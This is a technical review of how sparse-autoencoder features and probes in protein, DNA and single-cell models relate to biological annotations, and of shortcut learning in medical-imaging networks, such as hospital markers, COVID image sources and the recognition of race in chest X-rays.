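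A feature that detects a protein family can easily look like one that detects an unknown motif. Members of a family share many amino acids because they inherited them from a common ancestor, and a network can use any of these to recognise the family and predict the rest of the sequence. A feature that fires on one such amino acid helps the network even if that position has no special function. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein language models mainly store patterns of inherited variation rather than the physics of folding.

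Adams and colleagues also used linear probes on SAE features to predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat. The probes recovered some causes of these properties that biologists already knew. When a predictive feature had no known function, the researchers hypothesized that it reflected an unknown mechanism. A probe can't support much more than a hypothesis. If one protein family happened to be common in heat-loving microbes, a feature that detects that family would predict heat tolerance even if it responded to something unrelated to heat. Testing the probe on families excluded from its training data would help reveal this problem.

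Even a feature that matches a label can have the wrong name. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* describes a feature, f27416, that matches 17 known motifs, which have different functions but all occur at the same end of the protein chain. The feature fires in 96% of proteins with known motifs at that end, compared with 39% of randomly chosen proteins, and it can't detect motifs elsewhere. It evidently responds to something that motifs at that end share, and a researcher who named it after its best match would miss this.

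The same SAE has 6,421 features that fire on coherent stretches of 5 to 30 amino acids, while biologists have curated roughly 350 motifs. Only 146 features closely matched a known motif. But about 400 features respond almost entirely to a single type of amino acid, and others respond to simple repeats, so the unmatched features are not all undiscovered motifs.

### When unlabelled proteins look new

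A whole protein can also produce unusual activations in a network, and researchers may take that as a sign of new biology. Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* describes a test of this idea that used ESM-2's activations without an SAE. The team took about 600 proteins of unknown function from phages, viruses that infect bacteria. About 90 were far from every characterised protein in activation space and formed 31 clusters, as undiscovered families might.

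A search of the known protein sequences found near-identical relatives for 94% of the 600 and no relatives for 32. Only seven of those 32 were also on the list of 90. Whether ESM-2 represented a protein as unusual had almost no correlation with whether the protein lacked relatives.

The team then predicted the structures of the 32 and found no new folds. Six resembled known folds and four were too short to form a domain. The other 22 folded only weakly or gave no confident structure, which Lindsey takes to mean they are disordered fragments. That seems likely but not certain, because structure prediction is also harder for sequences without relatives.

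Lindsey concludes that most of these proteins aren't new, which is true in the sense that someone had already deposited almost the same sequence. But 82% of the matching entries were labelled "uncharacterized" or "hypothetical", and only about 10% supplied a specific function that the phage database had missed. For roughly 460 of the 600 proteins, the search found only another protein of unknown function.

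### Laboratory evidence

As of December 2026, no published laboratory experiment appears to have tested what an unannotated protein feature means. The closest work either starts from annotated features or tests something else.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* uses data from deep mutational scanning, in which a laboratory makes many slightly altered versions of a protein and measures how well each one works. Proteins lost more function when a mutation weakened a feature at more positions. This is good evidence that such features track something biological, but the researchers had already matched these features to known categories.

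The MotifAE paper compared its features with 177 existing mutation experiments. For each experiment, it picked the feature that best tracked how much each position mattered, and the median correlation was 0.41. Picking the best of 40,960 features inflates that number, but a single feature, f8824, had a median correlation of 0.36 across the experiments, which is much harder to attribute to luck. A feature that works in so many different proteins probably reflects some general property of important positions rather than an undiscovered motif.

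Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, designed proteins using its ESMC-based folding model and tested them in the laboratory. Depending on the target, between 36% and 88% of the compact designs bound to it. These results show that the model captures a good deal about how proteins bind, but the experiments didn't test what any particular SAE feature means.

The ESMC enzyme study lists 169,859 groups of poorly characterised proteins as possible enzymes for laboratories to examine. However, it selected them by searching Pfam labels for enzyme-related keywords, not by their SAE features. If a laboratory confirmed one of these enzymes, the discovery would be due mostly to Pfam's labels.

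An ordinary biochemical experiment could test the binding sites suggested by f/9046. A laboratory would change the amino acids at the proposed sites in some copies of the enzyme and nearby amino acids in others, then measure how well each version binds its sugar donor.

### Training features towards the labels

*ProtSAE* (2025) uses annotations during training, rather than only afterwards, to guide features towards known biological concepts. This is meant to stop a single feature from mixing several concepts, which is sensible for anyone who wants a detector that responds only to, say, ATP-binding sites.

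Guiding the training with labels makes a feature's agreement with those labels much less informative, because the training now rewards it. It could also hide missing annotations. If B2GFH1 were treated as a protein without a Nudix motif, the Nudix feature would be trained not to activate on it, and the clue that led Simon and Zou to the missing label might disappear. Many such clues would probably survive, since a few wrong labels have little influence among many correct ones. The CATHe classifier was trained on CATH's labels and still recognised millions of domains that lacked them.

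Unnamed concepts are more vulnerable to guided training, which could stretch a feature for one part of a domain to cover the whole domain, or split a feature that spans two categories into one feature for each. These changes would make the features match the annotations better and look easier to interpret. To find out what the guidance changed, researchers could train an ordinary SAE on the same activations and look for stable features that the guided SAE lacks.

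## What did genomic features that crossed the annotations reveal?

Feature f/19746 in the DNA model Evo 2 fires on viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes, a category biologists know well. It also fires on other DNA, including random sequences that researchers generated. It is one of the few features that one team described and a separate team then tested against expert labels.

### Viral DNA in bacteria

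Some phages insert their DNA into the genome of the bacterium they infect instead of killing it straight away. The inserted DNA is called a prophage, and the bacterium copies it along with its own DNA whenever it divides. Prophages mutate quickly and lose genes, so bacterial genomes also contain many broken remnants.

Bacteria keep much shorter pieces of viral DNA as a defence. In a CRISPR array, fragments taken from phages and other invaders, called spacers, sit between copies of a short sequence called a direct repeat. The cell uses the spacers to recognise the same invader if it returns. Prophages and many spacers therefore both come from phage DNA, but databases label them separately.

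### How the Evo 2 team found the feature

In a February 2025 preprint, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues looked for phage features the same way they had for protein-coding DNA, by comparing the SAE's average activations. They took stretches of 100,000 letters from 100 randomly chosen microbial genomes, each centred on a region that the program geNomad had labelled as phage. Feature f/19746 had the largest difference in average activation between the phage regions and the surrounding DNA.

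The team then compared the feature's activation in phage regions with its activation in other regions of the same length, apparently in the same 100 genomes. This is a weak test because the feature was picked from thousands using the same data. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), which searched the same SAE for other kinds of DNA, acknowledges this problem and describes its own findings as "descriptive candidate associations".

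*E. coli* provides better evidence because its prophage labels came from a different source, the RefSeq database. The feature fired on the labelled prophages, including a remnant called CPZ-55. The published plot looks tidier than the raw data because the team deleted any activation that had no active neighbour.

### Scrambled spacers

The feature also fired on the spacers of a CRISPR array in *E. coli*, and on the DNA just after the last repeat. To check whether the network had simply memorised the phages that the spacers came from, Brixi and colleagues edited the array and ran it through Evo 2 again.

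| Spacers | Repeats | Feature's activation on the spacers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | Present |
| Each one scrambled | Natural | Unchanged |
| Natural | All replaced with the same scrambled sequence | Missing on the first two spacers |
| Natural | Each replaced with a different scrambled sequence | Pattern gone |

A scrambled spacer no longer contains a recognisable piece of any phage, so memorised phage sequences can't explain the activation. The team concluded that Evo 2 associates CRISPR spacers with phage DNA in general.

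But the same results could also have a less interesting explanation: the feature responds to whatever follows a repeat. This would explain why the content of the spacers made no difference and why the feature fired after the last repeat. The most informative test replaced every repeat with the same scrambled sequence. Evo 2 processes DNA in order, so nothing marked the scrambled sequence as a repeat when it first appeared. By the third spacer, the sequence had appeared several times and the feature was firing again. So repetition seems to matter more than the particular letters of the repeat.

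But the positional reading doesn't easily explain why the feature fires on prophages, which don't sit between regularly spaced repeats. Both readings could be partly right. Evo 2 is trained to predict the next letter, and phage-like DNA is a sensible prediction after a CRISPR repeat, so the network could activate a phage feature before it has read any of the spacer. The feature would then fire on a scrambled spacer because of a reasonable prediction that turned out wrong. The SAE may also have merged two unrelated signals, or the feature may track something broader, such as DNA that doesn't resemble the rest of the genome.

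Interventions could help distinguish these possibilities. If f/19746 represents phage DNA, boosting it in an ordinary bacterial gene should make Evo 2's predictions more phage-like. Testing the feature on repeats with gaps far longer than those in any CRISPR array would show whether repetition alone is enough to activate it. The published edits all involve one array in one genome and change the input rather than the feature.

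Biologists have known about the link between spacers and phages since the mid-2000s, so it is not a new discovery under either reading. It is still unclear what Evo 2 represents. Goodfire, which helped to train the SAE, grouped prophages and CRISPR elements together as "viral derived sequences" that the model had learned to identify. That name is too generous for f/19746, because nothing about a scrambled spacer is viral.

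The preprint's abstract said that Evo 2 had learned "a breadth of biological features", including prophage regions. The abstract of the version published in Nature, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), says instead that the model "learns representations associated with biological features". This more careful wording is better because the experiments on f/19746 established only an association. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), which describes what the project added between the two versions, reports laboratory tests of DNA designed with the model but no further test of this feature.

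### Phage-like genes without a phage label

The feature also fired in regions that geNomad had not labelled as phage. Brixi and colleagues looked at the three where it fired most strongly across their 100 genomes and found genes typical of prophages, including integrases, the enzymes that insert a phage's DNA into the host's.

These could be missing annotations, but an integrase is weak evidence of a phage, because other kinds of mobile DNA use similar enzymes to insert themselves. The feature may therefore respond to other mobile DNA as well as prophages. Like Simon and Zou's three proteins, these examples can't show how often the feature is right when it disagrees with the label.

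### The feature on 80 labelled genomes

In March 2026, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues independently tested f/19746 as a prophage detector in *LAMBDA*. They collected 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, in which experts had marked 386 prophages, and ran Evo 2 and its SAE on all of them.

They scored each detector with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

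TP, FP and FN again count true positives, false positives and false negatives. TN counts true negatives, the places that neither the detector nor the experts mark. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. The measure suits this task because most of a bacterial genome is not prophage, so a detector that finds nothing would still be right about most of the DNA.

Feature f/19746 averaged 0.636, while a small neural network trained on labelled examples to identify prophages from Evo 2's activations averaged 0.680. The feature came from an SAE trained without phage labels, so the fact that it did nearly as well as the network is good evidence that it tracks something real about prophages.

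However, results varied a lot around the average. The feature fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it produced a noisy background or a few scattered activations unrelated to prophages.

Post-processing also accounts for part of these scores. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled the signal within each genome, smoothed it, merged nearby hits and discarded short ones. This raised the trained classifier's score from 0.439 to 0.680. They tuned these steps separately for each model, apparently on the same 80 genomes, which would slightly inflate all the scores.

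They suggest two reasons for the feature's unevenness. The first is that Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, since much of its training data came from organisms such as animals and plants. A general shortage seems unlikely, because microbial and phage sequences made up about 45% of the first phase of training and 31% of the second, but particular groups could still have been rare. The second is that Evo 2 may spread its information about prophages over several features or layers, so that f/19746 holds only part of it.

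The SAE could also be responsible. If a narrower feature has absorbed the phages of one bacterial group, f/19746 would not activate on them even though the network represents them well. The SAE's training data matters too. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found that Evo 2 SAEs recovered human genomic categories better when their training data mixed species and used longer stretches of DNA.

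The best detector on these genomes was geNomad, with a score of 0.794. It relies partly on similarity to known phage genes. The Evo 2 team had picked f/19746 because it agreed with geNomad's labels, but those labels are fallible. On average, about a quarter of what geNomad flagged lay outside the experts' labels.

### 305 regions that the experts had not marked

Lindsey and colleagues also checked what genomic models find outside the expert labels. They trained classifiers on seven families of DNA models, pooled the predictions of 17 of them, and kept every unmarked region that at least two had flagged. They reviewed the resulting 305 regions by hand, looking for the genes that build a phage's head and tail, insert its DNA or burst the host cell. The regions came from trained classifiers rather than single SAE features, so they are not direct evidence about f/19746.

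| Verdict | Regions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Likely phage | 22 | 7% |
| Possible phage | 92 | 30% |
| Weak phage signal | 113 | 37% |
| Genomic island or ICE | 31 | 10% |
| Genomic island | 16 | 5% |
| Unlikely phage | 31 | 10% |

A genomic island is a block of genes that a bacterium acquired from another organism. Like a prophage, an ICE (integrative and conjugative element) inserts itself into a genome, but it moves between cells by direct contact instead of inside a virus.

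The clearest case is a region of about 44,000 DNA letters in the bacterium *Gordonia iterans*, which fourteen models flagged. It is very probably phage DNA, because it has eight genes for the phage head and its packaging, ten for the tail and three for bursting the host cell.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that most of the 305 regions are genuine mobile DNA. That depends on how one counts the 113 regions with a weak signal, which have only one or two structural genes and are probably decayed prophages. Without them, 161 regions, just over half of the total, are likely or possible phages, islands or ICEs. Requiring only two votes from the 17 classifiers is also a lenient threshold, because several of the classifiers are evidently versions of the same network.

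The annotations omit the 22 likely phages, so the benchmark marks some correct detections as errors, and its scores are probably a little too low. Other databases may already record some of these regions, as with the labels missing from Swiss-Prot.

The review also could not have found an unfamiliar kind of phage. The reviewers judged each region by its resemblance to known phage genes, so they would have put a phage with unknown genes under "weak" or "unlikely".

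The errors were less common on easier material. The Evo 2 classifier wrongly reported phage 4.4% of the time on short fragments of bacterial DNA that the team had screened for phage sequences, compared with 12.5% on whole genomes before any clean-up. Whole genomes contain islands, ICEs and decayed prophages, and even specialists cannot always tell these categories apart.

### Labels drawn to fit the feature

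A feature can also appear to match an annotation because somebody adjusted the annotation. Human genes contain exons, which the cell keeps in its final RNA message, and introns, the stretches between exons that it cuts out. Brixi and colleagues report features for the first and last letters of exons. When they scored the first-letter feature, they counted any of an exon's opening 25 letters as correct, a length they chose because of where the feature fires. For the last-letter feature, they counted only the final letter.

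This is a sensible way to describe a feature, but it makes the score hard to interpret. Biologists don't use "the first 25 letters of an exon" as a category. Fixing the window in advance, or scoring the chosen window on a held-out set of genes, would have made the score more informative.

The same paper handles another feature more carefully. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so inserting or deleting one letter misaligns every group after it. Feature f/24278, from a second SAE trained without microbial DNA, fires after such frameshift mutations and after mutations that end a protein too early. It marks damage, whereas most annotations mark what a stretch of DNA normally does. The team picked it using 100 mutated sequences and measured its accuracy on a separate 500. Geneticists already class both kinds of mutation as severe, so this feature too reflects something real but already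 known.

Features that activate on short motifs near the start of genes would be a more promising place to look for something new. The team filtered these features by how sharply defined their motifs were, inspected the best ones by eye, and presented examples that closely resemble known binding sites for proteins that switch genes on and off. A list of equally sharp motifs unlike any known ones would have been more useful for discovery.

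Evo 2's exon and intron features also worked on a gene from the woolly mammoth, a species absent from the training data. Brixi and colleagues take this as evidence that the features generalise. However, they derived the mammoth's exon positions from the African elephant, whose genome was in the training data. The two species are so closely related that the test may have required little generalisation.

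### A viral feature in a model trained without viruses

In another case, a surprising feature revealed training data that had been included by accident. *Decode-gLM* (2025) describes SAEs trained on the Nucleotide Transformer, a family of DNA models from InstaDeep. One SAE feature matched an enhancer from cytomegalovirus (CMV), a stretch of viral DNA that strongly switches on nearby genes. The model's training data was not supposed to contain any viral genomes.

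The researchers traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases. Molecular biologists routinely put the CMV enhancer into the DNA they use to make cells produce a protein, so one plausible route is that laboratory DNA got into samples before sequencing. Had the researchers not traced the signal, it could have been mistaken for evidence that the network had generalized from the genomes of other organisms to viral enhancers.

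The feature correctly picked out a well-known viral enhancer. The error was in the description of the training data, so this case differs from a shortcut such as the bluish lamp in the skin example. Contamination is also unusually easy to confirm, because anyone can search the database for the viral sequence.

A broader check could easily have missed it. The Evo 2 team, for example, deliberately excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes from the training data, and confirmed that the model predicts their DNA badly. Its average performance on those viruses would hardly change if a few copies of one enhancer had stayed in the training data, whereas a feature devoted to that enhancer would stand out.

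*Decode-gLM* reports a control network with random weights, which confirmed that the features came from training. The researchers also used an antibiotic-resistance feature to push the model's predictions towards A1408G, a mutation known to protect bacteria from some antibiotics. A second SAE, trained on the directions the first one found, produced a more abstract feature linked to several HIV annotations. HIV is also a virus, so the same question arises about how its sequences reached the model.

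### Unlabelled features in single-cell models

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* catalogues more than 107,000 SAE features from Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on the gene activity of single cells. Depending on the layer, 29% to 59% of the features matched something in five databases of gene functions, pathways and interactions. The share was highest in the early and late layers.

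That is well above the share for ESM-2's protein features, but the matching was probably easier. Each feature in these networks corresponds to a group of genes, and the databases contain thousands of overlapping groups. A feature could match one of them without meaning quite the same thing.

The remaining 41% to 71% look like an obvious place to search for new biology, especially the ones the network relies on. A follow-up analysis removed 4,065 features from one Geneformer layer, one at a time, and measured how each removal affected features in later layers. Eight of the 20 features with the widest effects had no annotation.

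Eight of the 20 influential features, or 40%, are unlabelled, which is no higher than the share of unlabelled features overall. On these numbers, the influential features are about as well annotated as the rest, or slightly better, so there is little reason to conclude that the network depends most on biology that nobody has named. The eight may still deserve a closer look, and a search restricted to annotated features would have missed them.

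### How much do genomic models learn?

An unlabelled feature is a more credible lead if the network has learned something about the subject. How much DNA models have learned varies greatly by subject.

Lindsey and colleagues trained linear probes to tell phage fragments from bacterial ones, using each model's activations and those of a copy with random weights. On fragments of 8,000 letters, GENERanno, a model trained on bacteria, had a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.979, compared with 0.418 for its random copy. Evo 2 scored 0.974, but its random copy already reached 0.704, so a score of 0.7 on Evo 2 would not be evidence that the model had learned about phages in training. DNABERT-2, a smaller model, gained least over its random copy, scoring 0.734 compared with 0.650 on fragments of 4,000 letters.

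Results for gene regulation are much less encouraging. Liang, Wang and colleagues tested 11 models on several regulatory tasks and found only limited advantages over a random baseline (*Canonical self-supervised pretraining paradigm constrains the capacity of genomic language models*). They blame the training method. A liver cell and a nerve cell have almost the same DNA but use different genes, and a model given only the sequence has no information about that difference.

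Lindsey and colleagues think that earlier studies found little benefit from training because their tests were too easy. This may be true of some tests, but the subject matter probably also affects the results. *Hidden State Genomics* studied SAE features from the Nucleotide Transformer and found that they matched regulatory annotations inconsistently across layers. The features captured local properties of the sequence, such as whether the cancer drug cisplatin binds to it, better than they captured the wider logic of gene regulation.

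*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Evo 2's SAE features were more interpretable than its raw activations in 42 of 55 comparisons with human genomic categories. Both the features and the activations came from the trained network, so the comparisons can't show how much of the match is due to training. Researchers should therefore run the random-weights control on an unlabelled feature in human regulatory DNA before any laboratory experiment.

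## Which surprising medical imaging features were shortcuts?

One DNA model learned a feature for a viral enhancer, probably because laboratory DNA had contaminated its training data. Data collection has caused many more surprises in medical imaging, where every image carries traces of the machine and hospital that produced it. Some surprising imaging features have held up in new patients, but others were shortcuts based on those traces. Most of the studies tested what a network responds to but did not locate the feature inside it.

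### Knees, beans and beer

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Peter Schilling and colleagues at Dartmouth trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study of knee arthritis, according to Medical Economics (2024). *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a critique of the language people use about AI, calls the accuracy of the bean predictions "moderate".

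The researchers chose bean-eating as a deliberately absurd target, since knees don't show what someone eats. If a network can predict it from this dataset, predicting something plausible, such as future knee pain, is weak evidence that the network has found a sign of disease. Bean-eating serves as a control, like the deliberately empty candidates that researchers use to test SAE features.

Dartmouth Health reports that the team traced the predictions to confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. If people at one clinic eat fewer beans than people at another, a network that recognises the clinic can guess their diet. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network that could predict where a knee X-ray was taken. Hill says a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

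The team's attempts to remove these cues were only marginally successful, because the networks picked up other hidden patterns instead. Some of those patterns may have been anatomical. Men drink more beer than women on average and have larger knees, so beer is a more plausible target than beans. Comparing drinkers with abstainers of the same sex, age and weight, imaged at the same clinic on the same machine, would help separate anatomical cues from equipment cues, though neither would be a sign of beer itself.

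### Pneumonia and the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a much more detailed account of how a hospital shortcut arises. The researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured its performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1.

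The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals but only 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so recognising the hospital was very useful. Suppose a program gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. If ties count as half, then

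AUC = (*a* + *b*) / 2

where *a* is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and *b* is the share of the other images that come from NIH. The published results imply that *a* was about 0.92 and *b* about 0.80 in the test set, which gives an AUC of 0.86 without any attention to the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated 0.861 for this rule.

The AUC of 0.931 was inflated because it partly measured how well the network told the hospitals apart. On Mount Sinai images alone the network's AUC was 0.805, and on NIH images alone it was 0.733. The drop in Indiana therefore doesn't mean that the network was worse at recognising pneumonia there.

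Tests on outside data showed that something was wrong, but scores can also fall because a new hospital has different patients or labels. To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, each drawn equally from two hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and they varied only how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
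|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, the network did better on images from those hospitals but no better on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The apparent decline there is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

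A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But the token wasn't necessary, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Another network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with their colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

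### COVID-19 and the source of the images

Early COVID-19 research created an even stronger shortcut. Many teams took their COVID-19 images from one source and other images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* by combining 408 COVID-19 images from scientific papers and websites with NIH's collection of 112,120 images from before the pandemic.

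Their networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. The drop also occurred when the COVID-19 test cases were limited to those in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling is unlikely to explain it.

In the most direct test, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left and right markers, which looked different in the two sources, between a COVID-19 image and a negative one. The network's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. With natural logarithms, the odds fell by a factor of about 280 and rose by a factor of about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported *p*-values imply that none of these had as large an effect on the positive image,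 and only four did on the negative one.

One pair of images shows that a marker could dominate a prediction, but not how much the network relied on markers overall. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image also raised the log odds, by 6.57. Patients in the COVID-19 images tended to be positioned that way.

The networks may also have learned something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to make COVID-negative images look COVID-positive. It clouded the lungs, as the disease does, but also changed the markers and the image borders. The classifiers usually labeled the altered images as COVID-19, but this result doesn't show how much each change contributed.

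Even good results on outside data would not have ruled out shortcuts, because differences in patient positioning carried over from one dataset to the other and networks could recognise a patient's sex in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That interpretation is reasonable, but they did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts that carry over.

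Careful data collection helps prevent shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts the tests weren't designed to detect.

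### Why a heatmap was not enough

A heatmap colours each part of an image according to how strongly it affects the network's output. DeGrave and colleagues' heatmaps often highlighted the markers, which gave the researchers something to test. But some highlighted the lungs, and a doctor who saw only those might have decided the network was working properly.

The bean-eating predictions also came with heatmaps. A heatmap shows which part of an image matters to a prediction, but not which property of that part matters. If one hospital's machine produces images with softer contrast, the lungs in them will have softer contrast too. A network that relies on this contrast could produce a heatmap centred on the lungs without using any signs of disease.

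A heatmap also doesn't show what would happen without the highlighted region. In the neural network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, the corners of the image contributed especially strongly, but most other regions would have been enough on their own to identify the hospital. Swapping the markers was more informative than a heatmap because it changed the suspected cue and left the lungs unchanged.

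### Recorded race

The hardest case is a network's ability to recognise a patient's recorded race, which radiologists generally believe they can't see in an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the dataset and the racial group. It was 0.87 to 0.90 on chest CT scans from outside the training data, and 0.81 on mammograms from the same source as the training data.

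Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category, so there is no obvious reason for it to appear in an image of the lungs. They tested several indirect explanations.

| Possible explanation | What the model received | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Density and age | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Diagnostic labels alone | Up to 0.61 |
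| Several factors together | Age, sex, disease and body size | Up to 0.65 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped | 0.94–0.96 |

Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment also did well. But a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing the data may have left fewer images to learn from, but disease could also matter more than the labels alone suggest.

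The network could still predict race from severely degraded images. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at a resolution of 160 × 160 pixels, and race remained slightly predictable at 4 × 4. Adding noise reduced the AUC to 0.74–0.80, and blurring reduced it to 0.64–0.72. After one kind of filtering, the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the image was an X-ray, yet the network still performed well. In most cases, it did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole.

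Heatmaps did not help explain the result. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions the heatmaps highlighted, the AUC fell but remained at least 0.67. They found no region or level of detail that accounted for the result.

These experiments rule out several simple explanations, but they don't show that the signal is biological. Testing each recorded factor on its own can't exclude the combined effect of many small factors, or a factor nobody recorded. Performance on outside data is weaker evidence than usual, because US hospitals may share the practices that create the signal, just as DeGrave and colleagues' two datasets shared differences in positioning.

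### Race and the way staff take the image

Later work found part of the answer in how staff take X-rays. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) examined settings such as the view, which depends on how the patient faces the machine. According to *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), Lotter found that the view is a major contributor to the recognition of race. Patients too ill to stand often get a different view from those who can. If racial groups differ in how often they are too ill to stand for an X-ray, the view will correlate with race.

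According to *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), Lotter also reduced a racial gap in missed diagnoses by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view. That makes the explanation more convincing, because a change based only on the view narrowed the gap.

Evidence from heart ultrasound also suggests that confounders play a large part. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could predict age and sex across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't transfer well. The networks seemed to predict race through characteristics that differed between the groups in the data. This doesn't explain the chest X-ray results, where recognition of race did transfer.

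*RadDiff* (2026), which uses AI to describe in words how sets of X-rays differ, goes further and attributes models' recognition of race largely to non-biological confounders. Such descriptions can suggest which cues a model uses, but measuring a cue's contribution requires removing it or holding it constant. No one appears to have shown that acquisition settings account for an AUC as high as the one Gichoya and colleagues found, so an unknown part of the signal remains unexplained.

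Sutariya and Petersen tried removing parts of the image. They trained a network to diagnose disease, froze it, and trained a classifier to predict race from its activations. On external data, the AUC for race was 0.623 with whole images, 0.593 with images cropped to a box around the lungs, and 0.566 when everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them was masked. Cropping barely affected diagnosis, but masking reduced the diagnostic AUC from 0.742 to 0.696.

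The improvement is modest, and cropping did not affect race recognition on data from the original hospital. The race classifier was trained only on that hospital's data, so it may simply have transferred less well after cropping. These figures are not comparable with Gichoya and colleagues' results, because their networks were trained specifically to recognise race.

A network that contains information about race doesn't necessarily use it for diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes, a claim that goes beyond their experiments. Sutariya and Petersen cite earlier work in which networks trained to diagnose disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, so diagnostic training had apparently added little information about race.

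Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 diagnostic models for chest X-rays for differences between racial groups at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model's AUC differed significantly between groups. But false positive rates differed for 107 models at one hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease, and for 54 models at the other, by a median of 6. The models ranked patients about equally well within each group but gave some groups higher scores overall, so a single threshold produced more false alarms for those groups.

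The same pattern appeared when the researchers used an image network with random weights and trained only a simple classifier on its output. Unequal error rates are therefore poor evidence that a network learned a feature for race during its original training. These unequal rates still harm patients, and Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining the model.

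### Shortcuts in the models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models still have some of the old problems. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a network can detect the drain instead of the collapse, and then it will do best on patients doctors have already diagnosed. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an older network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. When they trained a probe on MedCLIP, a model that learned from X-rays and medical text, the AUCs were much closer, at 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

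MedCLIP may still use drains. Among images without a collapsed lung, probes on its later layers gave more confident predictions when a drain was present. Pedersen and colleagues also inspected five images and found that three labelled "no drain" contained one. Such errors make the two groups look more alike, so the true gap could be larger than 0.028.

Large general-purpose models can rely on similar cues. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested one on classifying chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the model's most important concepts, "wiring", responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which doctors attach to patients they are already worried about.

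Some models can answer many questions about images without seeing them. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested frontier models on benchmarks with and without the images. For every model and benchmark, the accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. This would be true of a model that scored 50% without images and 80% with them, so images may still help a lot, but a high score is weak evidence of visual understanding. The models' written reasoning could also appear to describe an image fluently when there was none, so it is no more conclusive than a heatmap.

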